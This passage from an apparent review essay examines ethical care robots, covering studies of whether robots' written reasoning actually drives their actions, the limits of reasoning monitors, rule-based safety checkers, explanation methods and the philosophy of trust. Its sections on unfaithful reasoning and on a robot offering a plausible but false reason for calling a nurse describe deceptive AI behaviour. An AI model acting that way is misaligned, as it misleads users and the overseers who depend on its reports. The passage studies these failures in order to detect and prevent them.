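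That checker is itself a learned model, and Google DeepMind warns that the earlier version's ability to stop near people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, cites tests on the second version of ASIMOV in which every major model, including GPT-5, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a robot's physical limits with physics and images. The tested models date from 2025, and Hansen and Xu report significant gains on safety instructions for the 2026 planner, so the figure may well be out of date for newer systems.

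### Does the written reasoning cause the action?

*Do What You Say* (2025) calls any mismatch between a robot's written plan and its physical actions an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". ("Chain of thought" means a model's written reasoning.) But a plan that matches the action isn't necessarily faithful, because a robot that notifies the nurse after every second refusal, whatever the drug, could still write a plan that cites the drug as the reason. To find out whether the written plan affects the action, an experimenter has to change the plan and see whether the action changes.

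In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movements. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks, all set in the same scene, so that only language could determine which task the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each success rate below comes from 600 runs and refers to the original task.

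| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Reasoning from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same wrong instructions and differ only in the reasoning. Supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks, so the text influenced the robot's movements rather than just describing them. It wasn't the only influence, though, because success was still 38 points below the normal rate. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that correct reasoning would narrow that gap to between 5 and 15 points.

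The second row is worrying for anyone who reads the reasoning to find out what a robot is about to do. In about three-quarters of those runs, the robot completed the correct task although the text named the wrong object. This shows that the robot can act without following the text. Because the experimenters had tampered with the reasoning, the figure doesn't measure how often reasoning normally misleads readers. Swapping objects in the reasoning had a much smaller effect, between 3.2 and 6.2 points, in three other sets of tasks where the robot depended less on language to know its goal.

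*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises another finding from this work: the robot's actions responded to the objects named in the reasoning, but not to the order of the steps or to spatial terms. If moral reasoning worked the same way, the word "nurse" might affect what Annie's robot does, while the clause about keeping her out of hospital might have no effect. This is speculation, because the experiments involved stoves and bowls, and no moral reasons.

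The results are also specific to one model in simulation. Trinh and colleagues mention a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which experimenters paired each instruction with reasoning for a different task. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. So a developer who claims that a robot's reasoning controls its actions needs to test that robot.

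### Consistency is weaker than faithfulness

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies self-driving cars and distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be one without being the other. In 200 examples from the Alpamayo family of driving models, further training often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

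Their definition of faithfulness is strict. Let *o* be what the car observes, and let the written reasoning consist of a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a manoeuvre (*z*₃), followed by the car's path *a*. In a faithful model, the observation affects the path only through the chain

*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*.

If an experimenter overwrites the manoeuvre with a different one, *z*₃′, then

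*p*(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*₃′), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = *p*(*a* | *z*₃′),

where "do" marks the experimenter's intervention. In other words, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image must have no other route by which to restore the original plan. DeepThinkVLA would fail an analogous test, since correct instructions often overrode the altered reasoning.

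It is impractical to train a model directly for faithfulness, meaning that its stated justification is how it actually chose its path, so Foutter and colleagues trained for consistency instead. They checked five pairs, including the description against the scene and the path against the justification, and passed a response only if all five were consistent. A faithful model would always pass if the judge were perfect. But a model can also pass by choosing its path some other way and writing a justification to match, so a pass does not establish faithfulness.

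On roughly 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 27.7% of responses passed before the extra training. Training only for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, with slightly less accurate paths. Google's Gemini judged the responses, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

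The team also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes. Both models' low scores seem more important than the difference between them. In one example, Alpamayo's reasoning was that the car should yield to a cyclist, but its planned path steered without slowing down. The edited images were unlike anything in the models' training data, and no car drove the planned paths, so the results don't measure how often such failures would happen on the road.

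### What text models can and can't tell us about robots

Much of the research on written reasoning concerns models that only produce text. Trinh and colleagues summarise two such studies. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the important steps must appear in the text, where a monitor can see them. When they forced a wrong step into the text, the model's final answer changed to match. But Shiromani and Richter (2026) found that monitors that performed well on average failed on exactly the cases where no other defence remained. Foutter and colleagues cite evidence that text models produce unfaithful reasoning in natural settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning became harder to monitor.

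None of these findings comes from a robot, so they may not hold for one. A robot that already sees the pill bottle and the phone may not need to write anything to act, so the argument from necessity might not apply to it. But the argument could apply quite well to deciding whether Annie's refusal is an informed one, which may take even a very capable planner several steps of reasoning. Settling this would require testing planners on such decisions.

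### Should high-stakes robots use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that when the stakes are high, developers should use interpretable models rather than try to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is one whose workings people can follow directly. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) reports that Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, and holds that they can be about as accurate as opaque ones. If she is right about a given task, an opaque model has little advantage to make up for its opacity.

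The main question for a robot is whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists for the task. One plausibly exists for choosing between Annie's three options, because a few explicit rules could make that choice once the robot knows what the drug is, how great the risk is and whether she has refused. Such a model is much less plausible for recognising a pill bottle under a newspaper, or for telling from her voice whether "not now, love" is a refusal. The explicit designs described earlier mostly avoided such recognition tasks. Farooq and Iqbal make a similar division, recommending decision trees or rules for critical ethical decisions where possible, and tools that explain complex networks after the fact for the rest. They offer no experiment to show how well the combination works.

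The opposing view is that developers can learn enough about an opaque robot by testing it, examining its internal states and keeping good logs. Google DeepMind's practice comes closest to this. Besides benchmarks, it uses automated adversarial testing, in which one model generates difficult tasks for the robot's model and another evaluates the responses. Other researchers try to predict failures. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a detector that uses a robot model's internal representations to predict when it is about to fail at handling an object. *When Reasoning Helps Action* proposes a monitor that uses the camera input and partial reasoning to estimate whether the completed reasoning will be correct.

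Testing can show what affects a robot's ethical decisions without anyone having to read the network. Suppose a tester takes a thousand cases in which someone refuses a heart drug, changes only the drug to a mild painkiller, and finds that the robot still notifies the nurse every time. Then the severity of the risk isn't affecting those decisions, and an explanation that cites the risk of hospitalization is unfaithful. After an incident, an investigator can likewise rerun the decision with one detail changed if a log holds the images, the prompt and the exact version of the model.

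But if notifications fell from 90% to 10% in that test, the tester would know that severity matters but not what the rule is. The robot might be responding to the drug's name, or to something in the prompt that happens to accompany it. The result also might not hold for a patient who refuses in another language or has a visitor in the room. A certifier with a readable rule could work out what the robot would do in those cases, assuming it perceived them correctly. So Rudin's argument is strongest for the ethical choice, and testing is more realistic for perception and movement.

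### Readable checks on a learned planner

This suggests a hybrid in which a learned model proposes what to do and a readable component checks it. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several. Safety Chip checks proposed actions against *temporal rules*, which state what must always, never or eventually happen, and in what order. If an action breaks a rule, Safety Chip blocks it and prompts the planner to try again. RoboGuard checks whole plans from a language model against rules that fit the current context. RoboSafe checks the proposed action together with recent events, and can block it or request a new plan.

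For Annie, a temporal rule might be that the robot must tell her it intends to notify someone about a refusal before it does so. If the planner proposes calling the nurse straight away, the checker blocks the call and the log records which rule the plan broke. Because the rule caused the block, that record is faithful in a way the planner's own reasoning may not be.

Developers can use similar rules to assess a robot after it has acted. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores recorded runs against formal rules about handling objects and interacting with the scene, and counts a run as safe only if it satisfies every rule that applies to the task. Safety and success are scored separately, so a robot that completes its task unsafely doesn't get full credit. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a related method that translates safety requirements from ordinary language into formal rules. Somebody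 has to check the translation, because a precise rule can still differ from what people meant.

These checkers resemble Arkin's ethical governor and share its weaknesses. They depend on accurate perception and can't prevent harm from inaction. If the planner never considers ringing Annie's daughter, no one can learn why from the rules. RoboSafe also generates its checks, so a reader can't assume that a person wrote or approved them. Sermanet and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a "safety brain", an independent module that would compare each instruction with a constitution before the robot's body carries it out. People could read its rules, but a learned model would still have to interpret them.

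A stronger hybrid would have the planner propose several options and an explicit, readable rule choose between them, as the Bristol robot's decision module did. The planner could estimate how likely each option is to harm Annie, and the rule could compare those estimates with a limit her family and doctor had agreed on. Her family could then see why the robot chose the nurse over a later reminder, but they would still have to rely on testing to know whether the estimates were accurate.

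## How does a robot's explanation depend on the transparency of its decision?

When the robot uses an explicit rule to choose between the options in Annie's case, it can keep a record of the choice. The record for the afternoon she refused her tablet might include the robot's belief that she had refused it, the three options with their estimated risks, the 1% limit, and the version of the rule used. The robot would still have to turn this record into an answer for Annie, who wants to know why it rang the nurse.

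Charisi and colleagues suggest giving home-care robots a "Why did you do that?" button. They expect its software to be fairly easy to write for a robot with a fixed set of responses, and much harder for one that learns its ethics. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) cites a workshop paper by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues on the same kind of button.

### From the log to an answer

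Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, sets out a procedure for agents that store beliefs, goals and plans. It needs a *trace*, which lists the agent's actions in order, and a *goal-plan tree*, which has goals at the top, the ways of reaching each goal below them, and single actions at the bottom. It also needs to know which conditions held when the agent made each choice. To explain an action, the software does the following:

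1. It looks for the action in the trace. If the action isn't there, the answer is "I didn't."
2. It climbs the tree from the action and collects the goals that the action served. It skips any goal that only offered a choice, because the chosen branch is more informative ("I wanted office coffee" rather than "I wanted coffee").
3. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible and the beliefs that ruled out other branches. It leaves out any condition that an earlier step of the plan had itself brought about.
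4. For each branch that was open but not taken, it adds a *valuing*, which states that the agent preferred the branch it took.

In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have used a colleague's card or bought better coffee at a shop, but it couldn't use the machine in Ann's office because Ann was out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the procedure returns six items: the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the beliefs that its own card was available, that a staff card was available and that Ann was out, and the preferences for its own card over a colleague's and for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

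All six come from the structures that produced the action, so the explanation is faithful if the agent chose by working through that tree. For Annie's robot, the same steps would give the goal of keeping her well, the belief that she had refused, and the valuing "I preferred notifying the nurse to reminding you later." Annie could have worked that out herself. A bare preference may be enough to explain a choice of coffee, but an ethical robot's preference is the part of its decision that most needs explaining. Winikoff notes that designers can give more precise reasons by adding each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree. For Annie, those reasons would be the recorded risks and the limit.

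### Why the nurse and not a reminder?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. Winikoff calls this alternative the *foil* and uses it to filter the full explanation. If Annie asks why the robot notified the nurse instead of reminding her later, she presumably accepts that it had to do something about the tablet, so the software drops the goals that both options serve. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that notifying the nurse was the first thing that surprised her. It keeps whatever is relevant to the point in the tree where the two options diverge. In the coffee example, asking "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" reduces the explanation from six items to two: the agent's own card was available, and it preferred to use it.

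Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated trees. The median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten items.

A full answer to "Why did you notify the nurse?" needs three facts: reminding Annie later would have exceeded the robot's risk limit, accepting her refusal would have exceeded it too, and notifying the nurse did not. If the question is why the robot notified the nurse rather than reminding Annie later, the robot can leave out the second fact and answer, "Waiting would have carried a 2% risk of serious harm, and my limit is 1%. Telling the nurse brought the risk down to 0.1%."

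The robot can only give this answer if it recorded the options it rejected as well as the one it chose. If Annie asks why it didn't ring her daughter, the honest answer is that it never considered doing so.

The filter can also remove information that people want. Winikoff showed participants several decisions by a pancake-making robot. For one decision, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that tossing the pancake hadn't occurred to them. When the listener doesn't name a foil, the procedure keeps every item that would matter against at least one possible foil, which is safer but makes the explanation longer. Winikoff recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by having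 the user state it.

### What would you do if the risk were lower?

Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask why the agent did what it did, from counterfactual ones, which ask about something that didn't happen, such as "What would you have done if the risk had been lower?" To answer that question, the robot needs the rule as well as the log, because it has to run the rule again with one number changed. It can then add, "If the risk of waiting had been below 1%, I would have reminded you later." A doctor who thinks 2% is too high for this drug now knows which estimate to check and how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

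The robot must explain its decision to ring the nurse using the version of the rule it was running that afternoon. If the manufacturer has since raised the limit to 3%, an explanation based on the current version would be correct for a decision made today but wrong for that one.

Annie might also want to ask such questions in advance. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a robot with an internal simulator, such as Winfield's, could give the user access to it, so that the user could ask "What would you do?" about an imagined situation. They think it unwise to let people discover a robot's ethics by trial and error. A care robot might describe what it would do in various situations, and what would happen as a result, while the user chooses its ethical settings. Answers about the future are less certain than a rerun of a past decision, because the robot has to predict the facts too. If it says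 "If you refuse your heart tablet tomorrow, I will notify the nurse", it ought to add that this depends on the level of risk and on a nurse being on duty.

### A plausible answer that is false

Suppose the robot had told Annie, "The nurse asked me to let her know if you missed a tablet." This is shorter than the true answer and has no percentages. Good explanations also often contain this sort of reason. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) gives the example of a drone that reached a location. The explanation that it executed a command to fly there is true but too obvious to help anyone. A more useful explanation traces the drone's intention back to its cause, another agent's request.

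Annie is unlikely to spot the falsehood just by thinking about it. Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports research in which people judged that explanations "do not make sense" when the beliefs, desires and intentions in them were inconsistent. The answer about the nurse is consistent, since a robot that wanted to do as the nurse asked would have notified her.

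Annie could check with the nurse, and that might expose the falsehood. But suppose that the nurse really had made the request a month earlier, and that the robot had stored it in a part of its memory that the decision rule never reads. The nurse would then confirm the story. The statement about the request would be true, and the explanation would still be unfaithful, because the request had nothing to do with the decision. Only the log can show this. It contains the three risks, the limit and the rule, and no step at which the request made a difference. (The log has to cover everything the rule can read, or the absence of the request proves nothing.)

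If Annie believes the false answer, she may persuade the nurse to withdraw the request, but the robot will still ring her next time. The true answer gives her an estimate and a limit that she can dispute.

A robot could give the false answer even if nobody intended to deceive her. If a language model writes the explanations from only a description of the situation and the action, it may well supply the most likely reason for ringing a nurse. Designers can reduce this danger by making the model work from the decision log and checking its answers against it afterwards.

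### How HERA finds the reasons for a moral verdict

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library by Felix Lindner and colleagues that assesses whether actions are morally permissible and can work out the reasons for its conclusions. *Ethics and Trust*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2019 seminar, includes Lindner's summary of the project and mentions Immanuel, a robot that uses HERA to discuss moral questions with people.

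*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) explains that a person using the HERA library first writes a causal model that lists the possible actions, background conditions and consequences. Each ethical principle is a logical formula, and a model checker tests whether the formula is true of the model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) counts HERA's ability to represent several ethical theories at once as an advantage, but points out that a person has to build the causal models beforehand and that the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. If the model of Annie's flat omits the distress that a nurse's visit causes her, that distress can't affect the verdict or appear among the reasons.

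Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, apply the method to plans with several steps. They take a plan whose first action is good and whose second and third are bad, and a principle that forbids any plan containing a bad action. The plan is impermissible, and the software looks for two kinds of reason:

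- A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict by itself. The badness of the second action is one sufficient reason, and the badness of the third is another.
- A *necessary reason* is a smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every sufficient reason. Here it contains the badness of both actions, because the plan becomes permissible only if both of them go.

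If a plan contains only one bad action, the two kinds are the same. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives the example of a plan that is impermissible because it involves lying.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the robot's decision. A stricter robot than Annie's might reject every plan that includes a bad action, and count both overriding a refusal and revealing health information as bad. If Annie's daughter asks why it won't notify the nurse, "Because that would reveal your mother's health information" is a true and sufficient reason. But if the daughter then gets Annie's permission to share the information, the robot still won't notify the nurse, because that would override Annie's refusal of the tablet and any help with it. The daughter would have learned about both obstacles at the start if the robot had given the necessary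 reason.

Annie's own robot had one sufficient reason for notifying the nurse: two options were over the limit and the third was under it. Making one of these three facts false, for instance by lowering the risk of a later reminder to 1%, is enough to change the choice. That is why the robot could give such a simple answer to the hypothetical question.

Krarup and colleagues also answer contrastive questions, by making a new plan. A user asks "Why A rather than B?" and names an ethical principle. The system then looks for a plan that includes B and satisfies the principle. If there isn't one, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes B, and reports what makes that plan impermissible.

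They illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. A system that follows a do-no-harm principle recommends leaving the lever alone. If the user asks why, it answers that pulling the lever would cause the one person's death, whereas refraining doesn't cause the deaths of the five. The user can then ask again under utilitarianism, which judges a plan by its outcome, and learn that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. This second answer may help the user decide what to do, but it doesn't explain the original recommendation, which the system didn't base on utilitarianism. A care robot that let Annie explore principles in this way would need to make clear which one it had used for its own recommendation.

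The team also tested whether people can learn a robot's principle from one explanation. They analysed answers from 245 people, who each read the robot's verdict on the trolley problem and a reason based on one of three principles. The participants then predicted its verdict on a case where the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Those who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing him than those who had read either of the others, so people did learn something about the robot's ethics from the explanations. Adding a contrast with the other option made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because people worked out the contrast for themselves. Krarup and colleagues caution that they tested only simple principles on one dilemma. A ranked list of principles with a 1% limit would probably be harder to infer from a single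 answer.

### Do machine ethics and explanation need each other?

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that engineers should build a robot's ethics and its ability to explain itself together. Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and has a limited battery. When a patient calls, the robot must choose between answering the call and recharging. It isn't told how urgent the task is, because patients might exaggerate to get served first. It has only probabilities for what the patient needs, which could be anything from a glass of water to resuscitation.

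Baum and colleagues first argue that ethical robots need to explain their decisions. Even a robot with excellent principles will sometimes act wrongly if its information is incomplete. For example, it may go to recharge because a patient who called probably wanted water, when the patient's heart had in fact stopped. People who see the robot leave can't tell whether it made a reasonable decision on poor information, malfunctioned, or had bad principles. With an explanation they could, so Baum and colleagues conclude that good ethical programming alone doesn't justify trust. They say only that explanation is one workable supplement, which leaves open whether something else, such as a long safety record, could also justify trust.

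Baum and colleagues argue in the other direction, that a robot needs ethics to explain itself. They want its explanations to give the reasons it acted on, which it can do honestly only if it used reasons to decide. They doubt that tuning a system of rewards and penalties is enough. Suppose the robot can resuscitate a patient now, but its battery will then die and it will miss later emergencies. The total expected reward might favour recharging, yet many people would think it wrong to leave the patient, and few would trust a robot that did. Baum and colleagues therefore want explicit moral principles in the decision process.

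This second argument seems right for moral questions but not for explanation in general. A satnav can explain a route without any ethics. A care robot that rings the nurse after every second refusal can cite that rule to explain why it rang, though it can't faithfully justify ringing.

Their design has the robot decide by weighing arguments, which it then stores. For each way the world might be, and each principle that applies in that case, the robot forms an argument for the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot adds up these strengths for each option, adds the option's *expected utility* (how well it serves the robot's ordinary goals), and picks the highest total:

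total for an option = sum of (probability × importance) + expected utility.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot is 70% sure that Annie understands what she is refusing, and gives a 30% chance that she is confused. A principle with importance 5 permits accepting an informed refusal, and a principle with importance 10 permits notifying the nurse about a confused one. Accepting then scores 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and notifying scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. Expected utility adds 1 to accepting and 2 to notifying, because the robot can get on with the laundry once the nurse takes over. The totals are 4.5 for accepting and 5 for notifying, so the robot notifies the nurse. Anyone who reads the stored arguments can see that the moral reasons alone favoured accepting, and that the utility of getting on with the laundry changed the decision.

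Baum and colleagues describe explanation as a by-product of this design. That is a little optimistic, since they leave open how to extract useful explanations from the stored arguments. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024 possible states of the world, and each may need several arguments. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which also favours explanation by argument, warns that a trace of logical deduction may be transparent to some people but opaque to others. Annie would still need something like Winikoff's filter to get an answer from the stored arguments.

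Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that, with this design, nobody can prove beforehand that the robot will always attempt a rescue, because a very probable minor consideration can outweigh an improbable grave one. They accept this for many uses but want firmer rules in dangerous settings. They also consider robots whose decisions come from a learned black box. Someone might reconstruct the arguments afterwards, perhaps from outside the system, but these could be rationalisations that don't reflect the true reasons. The nurse's request would be a good example of such a rationalisation.

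### Does a simple explanation have to be false?

Charisi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that any human-friendly explanation from a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". Their reason is that a learned system may give weights to a million features, but a person can take in only the few most important. They compare such explanations to telling small children that babies come from the store.

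But the comparison doesn't match the argument. Listing only the most important features omits information, whereas the story about the store adds something false. The robot's true answer to Annie left out the battery level, the camera images, the 5% risk of accepting her refusal and all of the code, but nothing in it was inaccurate.

People explain one another's behaviour in the same selective way. Miller's review describes *reason explanations*, which cite the beliefs, desires and values behind an action, and *enabling factor explanations*, which cite what allowed the action to succeed. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), drawing on work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, reports that about three in four explanations are reason explanations. If Annie says she took the bus because it was raining, nobody calls her explanation inaccurate for omitting that the buses were running. If a friend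 asks how she managed to get a bus on Christmas Day, she should mention the timetable instead of the rain.

People may not expect quite the same explanations from robots as from other people. According to Krarup and colleagues, de Graaf and Malle showed in 2019 that people use different explanatory tools for autonomous systems than for other humans. Annie would take it for granted that a nurse worries about missed tablets, but she may not know that the robot works with a fixed limit. So designers can't assume that a robot can leave unsaid everything a person could.

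An explanation can still mislead by leaving things out, and two checks help detect this. The first is whether the robot would have chosen differently without the cited reason or, if several reasons were each sufficient, whether the cited one would have been enough by itself. The 2% risk passes this check and the nurse's request fails it. The second is whether the missing information would change the listener's view of the decision. In the laundry example, "I was worried that you were confused" passes the first check, because the robot would have accepted Annie's refusal if it had been certain that she understood. It fails the second, since she would surely want to know about the laundry.

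Charisi and colleagues have a stronger case when a decision depends on a million small influences. Suppose the top five features account for only 4% of the result. Removing them might not change the decision, so "I did it because of these five" would be false. The system could still truthfully say that no short list of reasons decided the result and that these five counted most. Annie would learn very little from that, and her family might reasonably decide that such a system shouldn't choose what happens when she refuses a tablet.

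## When is it reasonable for a person to trust a robot?

Suppose the robot has truthfully told Annie why it rang the nurse, and her daughter has checked the answer against the log. They now understand one decision, but that doesn't settle whether Annie should leave the next one to the robot. Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word here, because Annie can only rely on a robot, as she relies on a kettle.

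### Relying on habits and trusting good will

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trust means depending on someone's good will, which leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock, but they relied on his habits, not on his good will towards them. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed them or even let them down.

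Many relationships involve both reliance and trust. Customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits.

Baier also asks what people trust each other *with*. Someone who trusts leaves something she cares about with another person, who usually has some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well.

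Ethical robots also have discretion. A robot that decides which refusals to report will eventually meet a case that neither Annie nor its programmers foresaw. A dispenser that locks after the daily dose has no such decisions to make, so Annie only needs to expect it to keep working as before. Good will helps people handle unforeseen cases, because a friend who wishes Annie well will try to do right by her even without instructions. Baier holds that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. Taken literally, this seems to rule out reasonable trust in robots, since a machine without feelings is indifferent to everyone.

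### Is it a category mistake to trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that nobody can trust an AI system. It criticises a European Commission expert group for wanting people to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. According to *Keep Trusting*, one member of that group, Thomas Metzinger, called this idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thought only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

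Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the *rational* account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do as expected, whatever their motive. On the *affective* account, it means expecting them to act out of good will and to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the *normative* account, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do, and holding them responsible if they don't. All three require the person trusting to have confidence in the other party, believe them competent, and be vulnerable to what they do. Ryan grants that AI can meet these conditions. But he argues that an AI system feels nothing, so it can't be moved by anyone's trust, and that it isn't appropriate to blame it. That leaves only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust.

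Ryan illustrates the point with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which seems wrong. Ryan also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light although Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no choice.

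The employer example shows that motives matter, but he isn't much like a robot. Fear of sanctions keeps him from acting on a bad motive, and the women would suffer if the sanctions disappeared. A robot that runs on explicit rules has no suppressed wish to treat Annie badly. It doesn't care about her, yet its decisions can still depend on her interests, as they did when the risk of serious harm settled the choice in favour of the nurse. The main question is therefore whether good will requires feeling, or only a dependable response to someone's interests. Ryan's argument works only if good will requires feeling. He limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, but it would also apply to a system with broader abilities if that system still lacked feeling.

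His practical warnings hold either way. Annie may confide in the robot because she mistakenly believes that it is fond of her. Calling a robot trustworthy may also help its maker avoid responsibility, just as a car manufacturer might blame a crash on the car's own decisions.

### Trusting the maker, or the machine after all

One reply, mentioned earlier, is that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Ryan can accept this, since he thinks eBay's users rely on its algorithms but can trust the company and the people who work there. This directs trust towards somebody who can be held responsible for what happens. But Annie has never met anyone from the company that built her robot and, much like the shopkeeper, the company wants her to be well as long as this is good for business. Even a well-meaning company may have built a robot that misinterprets "not now, love".

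Regulation can make up for some of this. Duenser and Douglas point out that a person may distrust a company's values and still trust the rules it has to follow. As a side effect, they say, people may attribute a company's good conduct to the controls rather than to its character.

Other philosophers defend trust in the machine itself. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Good will can strengthen this disposition but isn't required. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, some intended by its designers and others acquired through a history of successful performance. The function of Annie's robot is to keep her safe and well, so it would fail in an obligation if it ignored a dangerous refusal. Kant, by contrast, had no obligation to his neighbours to get up on time. An account like this needs a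 limit on which functions count. If a company built a robot to pass Annie's conversations to her insurer, the robot's success at this shouldn't make it more trustworthy to her.

The psychologist Bertram Malle starts instead from what people ordinarily mean by trust. In a talk summarised by Fisher and colleagues, he suggests that trust has no single correct definition, because people's concept of it has several dimensions. They may see an agent as *capable* and *reliable*, the two parts of performance trust (he calls it capacity trust). They may also see it as *sincere* and *ethical*, the two parts of moral trust. Malle offers evidence that ordinary people draw these distinctions, and has developed an instrument for measuring them.

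How people use a word can't prove that a robot can be sincere, but Malle's dimensions turn much of the dispute into questions that someone can investigate. These include whether the robot can recognise a refusal and does so every day, whether its explanations are faithful, and whether it gives Annie's privacy an acceptable weight. *Trust in Medical AI* takes a similar approach. It separates trust between people from trust in AI, but gives both a common core of reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability.

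If trust means being willing to be vulnerable because one expects competence or a good disposition, then Annie can trust her robot. Ryan would say that she relies on it instead. She is equally vulnerable either way, so she needs good grounds for trusting or relying on it.

### Certification and shared values

Some of those grounds can come from certification. Fisher and colleagues report that Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who spoke at the same seminar as Malle, distinguishes trust in a process from trust that a robot shares one's values. He holds that certification can achieve only trust in a process. The second kind of trust requires the robot's values to match those of its individual user, so that it can treat her as an "end" in Kant's sense, roughly someone whose own purposes matter. He doubts that this is possible under the technology sector's existing economic structures.

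A certifier could confirm that Annie's robot applies its 1% limit correctly, but not that 1% is the limit she would choose. A neighbour with the same robot might prefer a 5% risk of serious harm to having a nurse know her business. If users could set their own limits, certification would come closer to what Matthias wants, because a certifier could check that each robot follows its user's limit. His economic worry would remain, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its robots report more refusals than patients would like, and not to disclose it.

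Baier proposes a test that applies well to such a company. She suggests that a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. In an earlier example, the robot notified the nurse partly because it could then get on with the laundry. If the company relies on Annie not knowing this, and she would withdraw her trust if she found out, the relationship fails the test. Baier admits that her test covers only two parties at a time, but Annie's trust in the robot also depends on the nurse, the certifier and whoever regulates the company.

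### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Many writers expect explanations to supply the missing grounds for trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, use the name *explainability-trust hypothesis* for the assumption that explainability is a suitable means of facilitating a person's trust in a system. They quote a dozen papers that make this connection, and another five that are more cautious and mostly refer to "appropriate" trust. Experiments don't support the hypothesis as a general rule, as the next section describes.

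Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might not increase trust. The person may already trust the system completely. The explanation may reveal a problem, or the person may be unable to understand it or use it to evaluate the system, as Annie would be if someone gave her all 13 regions of GenEth's principle. If she trusts the robot less after learning about the laundry, the explanation has worked.

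They recommend that engineers aim for trustworthiness instead, and define it in two parts. A system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if

- (a) it works properly in that context, and
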